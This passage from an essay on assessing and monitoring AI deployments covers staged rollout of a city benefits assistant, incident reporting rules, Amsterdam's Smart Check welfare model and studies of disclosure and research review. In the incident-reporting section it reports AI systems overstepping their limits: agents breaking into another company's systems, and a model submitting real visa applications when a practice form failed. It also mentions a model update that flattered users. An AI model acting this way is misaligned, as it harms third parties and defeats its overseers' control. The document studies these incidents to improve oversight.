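Someone has to watch for problems during each stage. Sidhu and colleagues describe how large providers screen conversations with fast automated filters, examine suspicious ones with slower software, and periodically search their logs for patterns the filters missed. Automated monitoring still misses a lot, and they cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The city may learn more from a lawyer who asks tenants at court whether they used the assistant than from any software. Advisers could also record every caller who mentions a wrong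 answer.

The signals need thresholds, or staff will argue about each one. In the early stages, the city could pause the trial after one confirmed loss of a home or benefit. It would use the pause to investigate, because one case in 1,000 conversations is too little to judge the assistant by: it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The rule would have to change at full traffic, when even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about one case a month. The city could then pause for several cases in a month, or for any mistake that returns after the provider says it has been fixed.

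A named official, with a deputy at weekends, needs the authority to switch the assistant off without first persuading the provider or the manager responsible for the launch. OpenAI took about a day to fully roll back a GPT-4o update that had made the model's replies too flattering. At full traffic, a day's delay would mean about 3,300 more conversations with the city assistant and, at the rate above, three more people harmed.

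The city should also rehearse reversing a release. If it restores the March version in May, the assistant may give residents March's deadlines. A rehearsal on a quiet morning would reveal this and show whether residents can find the telephone number when the assistant is off.

Finally, each stage needs a way to put things right for people the assistant harms. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify the responses to AI incidents that news articles reported, across 6,893 database entries. The responses ranged from switching off a feature to denying responsibility. In one case, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the information that would lead to a correction. The city can't use their study to choose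 a remedy, because it covers what the press reported and not whether the responses worked. The city could still agree beforehand who pays for a lost benefit and set aside the money, so that a tenant doesn't have to sue.

### More harm from a safer system

Total harm can rise as a release grows, even while the system improves. If the provider halves the assistant's rate of harm to 1 in 2,000 while the city expands its use from 5% of traffic to all of it, the average number of people harmed each month rises from 5 to 50.

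Mengesha and colleagues estimated that something similar happened with chatbots in the United States. Among conversations in which people sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, they counted those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
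| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by about 44% |

The chatbots gave harmful responses in a smaller percentage of conversations, but people had so many more conversations that the total number of harmful responses rose by 1.6 million. Reporting only the percentage or only the total would be misleading.

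The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other chatbots and treat teenagers and adults alike. Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "mitigating" when exposure rises but harm per use falls. Their model assigned this classification a probability of 58.6%, compared with 9.8% for "escalating", in which harm per use also rises, and 31.6% for the possibility that the data can't settle the question. They warn that total harm can be large and growing even when the trend is "mitigating". The city should therefore publish both harm per use and total harm, and check before each stage whether it would accept the total at the new level of traffic.

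### What a rollback cannot undo

After a rollback, tenants who have the wrong date will still act on it. The provider should therefore search past conversations for the same mistake, and the city should contact the people who received it while they can still appeal. To do this, the city must keep the conversations and some way to reach the users, which creates a privacy risk. As a compromise, the city could let residents leave a telephone number for corrections, then delete it once the longest appeal period has passed.

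Dependence is harder to reverse. Suppose the advisers can take 300 extra calls a month. If the city withdrew the assistant after full release and one in ten conversations became a telephone call, the advisers would receive 10,000 extra calls a month. They might also be out of practice if they had stopped answering routine questions. The city could permanently reserve some questions for human advisers, and postpone any cuts to the telephone service until the assistant has run at full traffic for a year.

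Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so a developer that wants to publish them should do so last, after the stages it can still reverse.

### Gaps in incident reporting

A city that discovers a fault may not be the first to encounter it. Other organisations' reports could have warned it, but current rules require few of them. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, for example 10 days after a death and 15 days in most other cases. The Act counts only incidents that caused actual harm, so near misses don't have to be reported. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the authorities don't have to combine the reports or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. In May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

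Even dramatic events can fall outside these laws. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules didn't require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

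Much of the public's knowledge therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model meant to fill in a practice version of a US government form had found the real website when the practice form failed to load. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, none of which the government processed. In response, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so, while three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

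The city would not learn from any of this that the same assistant had given tenants in another town the wrong date. To close part of that gap, its contract can require the provider to pass on every harm and near miss from other customers within a few days. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that a first report mark each fact as known, estimated or unknown and leave the full explanation for later. The provider could then warn the city about a wrong deadline before anyone had worked out the cause.

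## How often assessments catch the harms that follow

The natural way to judge an assessment is to compare the harms it predicted with what the system later did. This comparison requires the original assessment, good records of the outcome, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Outsiders seldom have all three. In one case they had most of what they needed, because a city gave journalists its model, test results and internal documents on request.

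### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and nearly 35,000 parents faced false accusations, a scandal over which the government resigned in 2021. The main account of what Amsterdam tried to do differently is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

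Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. Its developers chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

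The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, objected. In response, the city used fewer variables and dropped age, but in March 2022 the council still asked it to stop. The council wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city first ran the model on about a year of earlier applications. Experts then checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

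| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the measure in the second row, the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but by the third it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag against them was more often a mistake. When the groups differ in how many applications deserve investigation, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also measured its own caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

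To correct the model, the developers changed the weight of past cases in its training. Among people with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases with serious errors and more weight to cases without them. They did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. The gap on the chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew. So did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

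The pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

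Part of the problem was the training data, in which more than half of the past cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flag about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the score at which the model flagged someone was therefore too low, which the city could easily have changed. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, close to its earlier rate, a 22% difference would mean about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

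### Whether the assessment failed

The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, states that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. The pilot contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second. Both claims were still in the entry after an edit in September 2025, although the entry lists the system as out of use.

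The assessment did much better at protecting people. The city found the model's faults in a pilot of 1,600 applications and stopped, whereas the childcare algorithm ran for years. The pilot served its purpose by ending an unfit system, although Lighthouse Reports describes it as "ultimately a failure". The earlier tests failed, because they made the model look ready.

Some critics had been more sceptical. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting could leave hard-to-detect biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women. Members of the Participation Council feared discrimination from the start. They can fairly say that events supported them, but they would probably have opposed the system even if the pilot had gone well, so the case doesn't show that they were better forecasters. Their strongest objection, about proportionality,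 hardly depended on a forecast. The city would have saved most of the money if it had accepted that objection after three meetings.

Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair either. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. The caseworkers' bias may be the assessment's most useful finding, since it affects applicants if the system is not released.

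### Company filings and later incidents

A single city can't show how often assessments work. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, came closer to measuring this by using company filings. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must publicly describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

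Language models sorted the incidents and the passages about AI in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. An incident counted as disclosed if a filing mentioned its type of risk at all. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. It had not disclosed the relevant type when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and its next filing didn't mention that type either.

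Half of the incidents were of a type that the company did not disclose either before or afterwards. The share depended heavily on the kind of harm, such as "system failures" (errors, breakdowns and security holes) or "social system harms" (damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power).

| | System failures | Social system harms | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
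| Company disclosed the type beforehand | 62% | 1% | 45% |
| Company disclosed it in the next filing | 67% | 2% | 50% |
| Disclosed beforehand if types are shuffled | 54% | 29% | 45% |

For the last row, the researchers randomly swapped the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, to see how many matches would occur by chance. The 62% for system failures is only 8 points above the chance rate. The 1% for social harms is far below it, so chance can't explain the gap between the two. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms.

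These figures are weak evidence about what companies foresaw. A company can expect a harm and leave it out of its disclosures because it would cost investors little. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single incident matters much to a company that size. Companies can also disclose a risk that nobody there has examined. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that disclosed cybersecurity risks had some connection with later breaches until official guidance in 2011 led companies to mention such risks regardless. Something similar may explain why the share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies seldom wrote about the incidents themselves. After 23 of the 1,901 incidents, the company revised its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved,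 and after another 33 it reported the incident.

A *model card*, a developer's published description of a model, would be closer to a real assessment. Allmendinger and colleagues mention an earlier study that compared model cards with incidents and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

Even so, it should worry an assessor that the missing harms all fall on the public at large, so there is rarely an identifiable victim who can sue. Nobody will sue the city, for example, because its assistant made bad benefit rules easier to tolerate. If legal cost determines what goes into an assessment as well as a filing, both will omit that harm.

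### Incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, started from the harms and asked where things had gone wrong. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly might have. After a pilot round, two team members coded each incident independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They assigned each incident at most one type of harm to the child, one type of wider harm, and one main failure, the one most directly involved.

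| Main failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 (59%) | Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds |
| Misuse | 297 (22%) | Pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nude images of classmates |
| Model errors | 196 (15%) | A school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun |
| Handling of data | 59 (4%) | Leaks of children's private information |

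The most common harms to the child were to dignity and identity (475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualization) and to psychological health (409). Like other incident collections, this one probably undercounts harms that develop slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone cannot predict the most commonly documented harms. In one of their cases, the girls in Almendralejo had never used the app, so checking its users' ages would not have protected them. In another, a 14-year-old who died by suicide had talked to a companion chatbot for months, and a test that checks one reply at a time could pass every message in such a relationship. In a third, the weapons detector made an ordinary mistake, but armed police handcuffed a student because nobody had to confirm the alert first. An STPA diagram of who controls what would have included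 the police.

The title overstates what the data show, though. The researchers did not look up how the models in these incidents had scored on benchmarks, so some may have scored as unsafe on those too. The 59% also depends on what coders count as a deployment failure. They counted Snap's chatbot as one, yet a tester posing as a 13-year-old could have found the problem by talking to it. Before discussion, coders' agreement on failures was only 0.67, and the researchers call those findings provisional. Coders disagreed most often about which of two neighbouring codes to use, such as breaking social norms and breaking regulations. Both count as deployment failures, so those disagreements would not change the totals in the table.

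### Why researchers seldom look ahead

Some harms are missing from assessments because nobody looked for them. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom had released systems to the public. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively, and four said they spent no time on it. The researchers thought about consequences when a form required it or after something had gone wrong.

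Eighteen had already had that second experience. One researcher's team put a prototype online expecting few visitors, and it received more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Another saw problems in a project only after reading comments about it on Reddit, and then changed research topics.

The interviewees gave several reasons, including that they had no method to follow and that academia rewarded fast publication. Some believed that well-intentioned work needed less scrutiny, or that a prototype was too obscure for anyone to misuse. Several relied on their university's *institutional review board*, which approves research on human subjects. Under US rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the research, so they did not provide the check these researchers expected. Junior researchers expected their supervisors to notice problems, while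 some professors assumed that students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, and a company with lawyers and a safety team may behave differently. But the interviews suggest that telling researchers the subject is important would change little, because they already agree; a deadline with something at stake might do more.

### Reviews tied to money or publication

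In 2020, Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review began requiring researchers who applied to an AI grant programme to describe their project's risks to society and say how they would reduce them. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal, and the programme released no money until the review was complete. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) mentions an earlier British experiment in which nanoscientists had to submit a list of risks with a grant application.

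*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first year and 41 proposals. One was for an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. Reviewers pointed out that it could score well by focusing on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those likely to drop out, who are often poorer. Assessors hope to find such gaps between an objective and its purpose before anyone writes code. The researchers promised to test the tutor with diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity. Reviewers raised new risks in 26 of the 35 smaller proposals.

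All the researchers who answered a survey said they would submit to the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. Because so few answered, Stanford University gives a range of 37% to 77% for that figure. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name something they had changed, including one who was considering rebuilding the project around privacy. Six were too early in their projects to say, and six reported no change, one of them because the data had already been collected.

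Nobody had measured the researchers' habits before the review or followed a group that went without one, and some researchers had applied because they liked the idea of being reviewed. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reports that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024. The institute reports how often each type of risk came up, including bias in 80% of projects, but not whether any of the harms later occurred.

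Reviews at the end of a project seem to achieve less. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers that reviewers for ICLR, a large AI conference, had flagged on ethical grounds. It found 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. Of these, 217 had no relevant changes, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76 (17%) had changes in the methods or procedures at issue, such as removing names from data or obtaining consent. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

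The 17% could be too low, because the study couldn't count projects that authors abandoned after a flag, or too high, because some authors would have made the changes anyway. It comes from reading papers, while Stanford's 58% comes from asking people who had just received a grant, so the two figures aren't comparable. Timing is still a plausible cause of the difference. Stanford's reviewers commented before most of the work was done and controlled the funding, while the conference's reviewers commented on finished experiments and had no influence after a paper was rejected.

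A funder could test this by randomly assigning half of its successful applicants to an early review. After two years, people who didn't know which projects had been reviewed would compare the finished work with the original proposals. Neither of these studies used this design.

### Why a success rate is hard to measure

Even a change in design may not prevent harm. Suppose two cities release the same assistant, and each lists 20 possible harms beforehand. Five of the 20 would happen unless fixed, along with two that neither city thought of. One city fixes the five and the other fixes nothing.

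| | City that fixes the five | City that fixes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that occur | 2 | 7 |
| Of those, harms on its list | 0 | 5 |
| Listed harms that never occur | 20 | 15 |

The first city's residents suffered two harms instead of seven, but anyone who scored the lists against later incidents would conclude that the second city had assessed its system well and the first had raised 20 false alarms. Prevented harms leave no record, which also makes Lazar's claim that early warnings reduced discrimination hard to check.

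Outsiders can rarely see the lists. Amsterdam complied at once when Lighthouse Reports asked, but the journalists had previously fought for more than a year to obtain similar material elsewhere. Sometimes little such material existed. Rotterdam told them that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public systems in use are still comparatively rare.

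Some harms also take a long time to establish. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really identify discrimination once it has occurred. Researchers who counted incidents after three months would record harms that nobody had yet noticed as harms the assessment had prevented.

Hindsight also distorts the scoring. After a tenant has lost a home, the warning "the assistant may give inaccurate advice" reads like a prediction of that loss. People who know the outcome also tend to overestimate how easily they would have foreseen it. The judgement that OpenAI should have anticipated that its GPT-4o update would flatter users may reflect this bias, although researchers had described the danger in writing two years earlier, which supports the judgement.

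### Sealed assessments

A better study would fix the predictions before anyone knows the outcome. It could work like this:

1. Before release, each of several hundred deployers gives an independent body a dated copy of its assessment. The deployer keeps its own copy and acts on it.
2. The assessment ranks its 20 most important harms, so that nobody gains by listing 500. Each entry says who would be harmed, how, and how often, both with the planned remedy and without it.
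3. For two years, investigators who haven't seen the assessments record what goes wrong. They use complaints, court files, surveys and random samples of the system's output as well as the news.
4. Other people match the recorded harms to the entries, under rules written in advance.
5. They repeat the matching with assessments of similar systems from other places.

The last step estimates how many harms a list would catch by luck, as the shuffling did in the study of filings. Suppose investigators find eight harms from the city assistant, five of which are on the city's list. If the lists of other cities with similar chatbots contain four of the eight on average, then most of the city's success comes from harms that anyone would list, and its tenants' meetings and diagrams added about one more.

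A stricter check compares the stated frequencies with what happens. About a tenth of the harms that deployers gave a 10% chance should occur. OpenAI's deployment simulation already allows a similar check on forecasts of a model's misbehaviour. The forecast for a system without its remedy is harder to check, since nobody should release the faulty version to find out. Testers can run that version offline on the same questions, but this measures only the wrong answers it would have given, not what people would have done with them.

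Researchers would need a comparison group to learn whether assessments prevent harm. Leaving some systems unassessed would be hard to defend, but a government could require a basic assessment of all of them and choose at random which also get an outside review. If 30% of systems had a serious incident within two years and the outside review cut this to 20%, the trial would need about 290 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

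Companies may refuse to take part because a written prediction could be used against them in court, as proof that they foresaw the harm. Promising never to release the documents would reassure them but deprive victims of evidence. A compromise would protect predictions the company acted on and leave the rest open to the courts. Some companies would still leave out the harms they fear most, and the study could detect this if serious harms were missing from the lists more often than minor ones.

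A single city can run a small version of this test on its own. It could leave a sealed list of the 20 harms it predicted with the council's clerk. A year later, a housing charity that had not seen the list would ask tenants and advisers what had gone wrong, and officials from another town would compare the charity's findings with the city's list. If the city had missed three of the eight harms the charity found, it should find out who could have told it about them and invite those people to help assess its next system.
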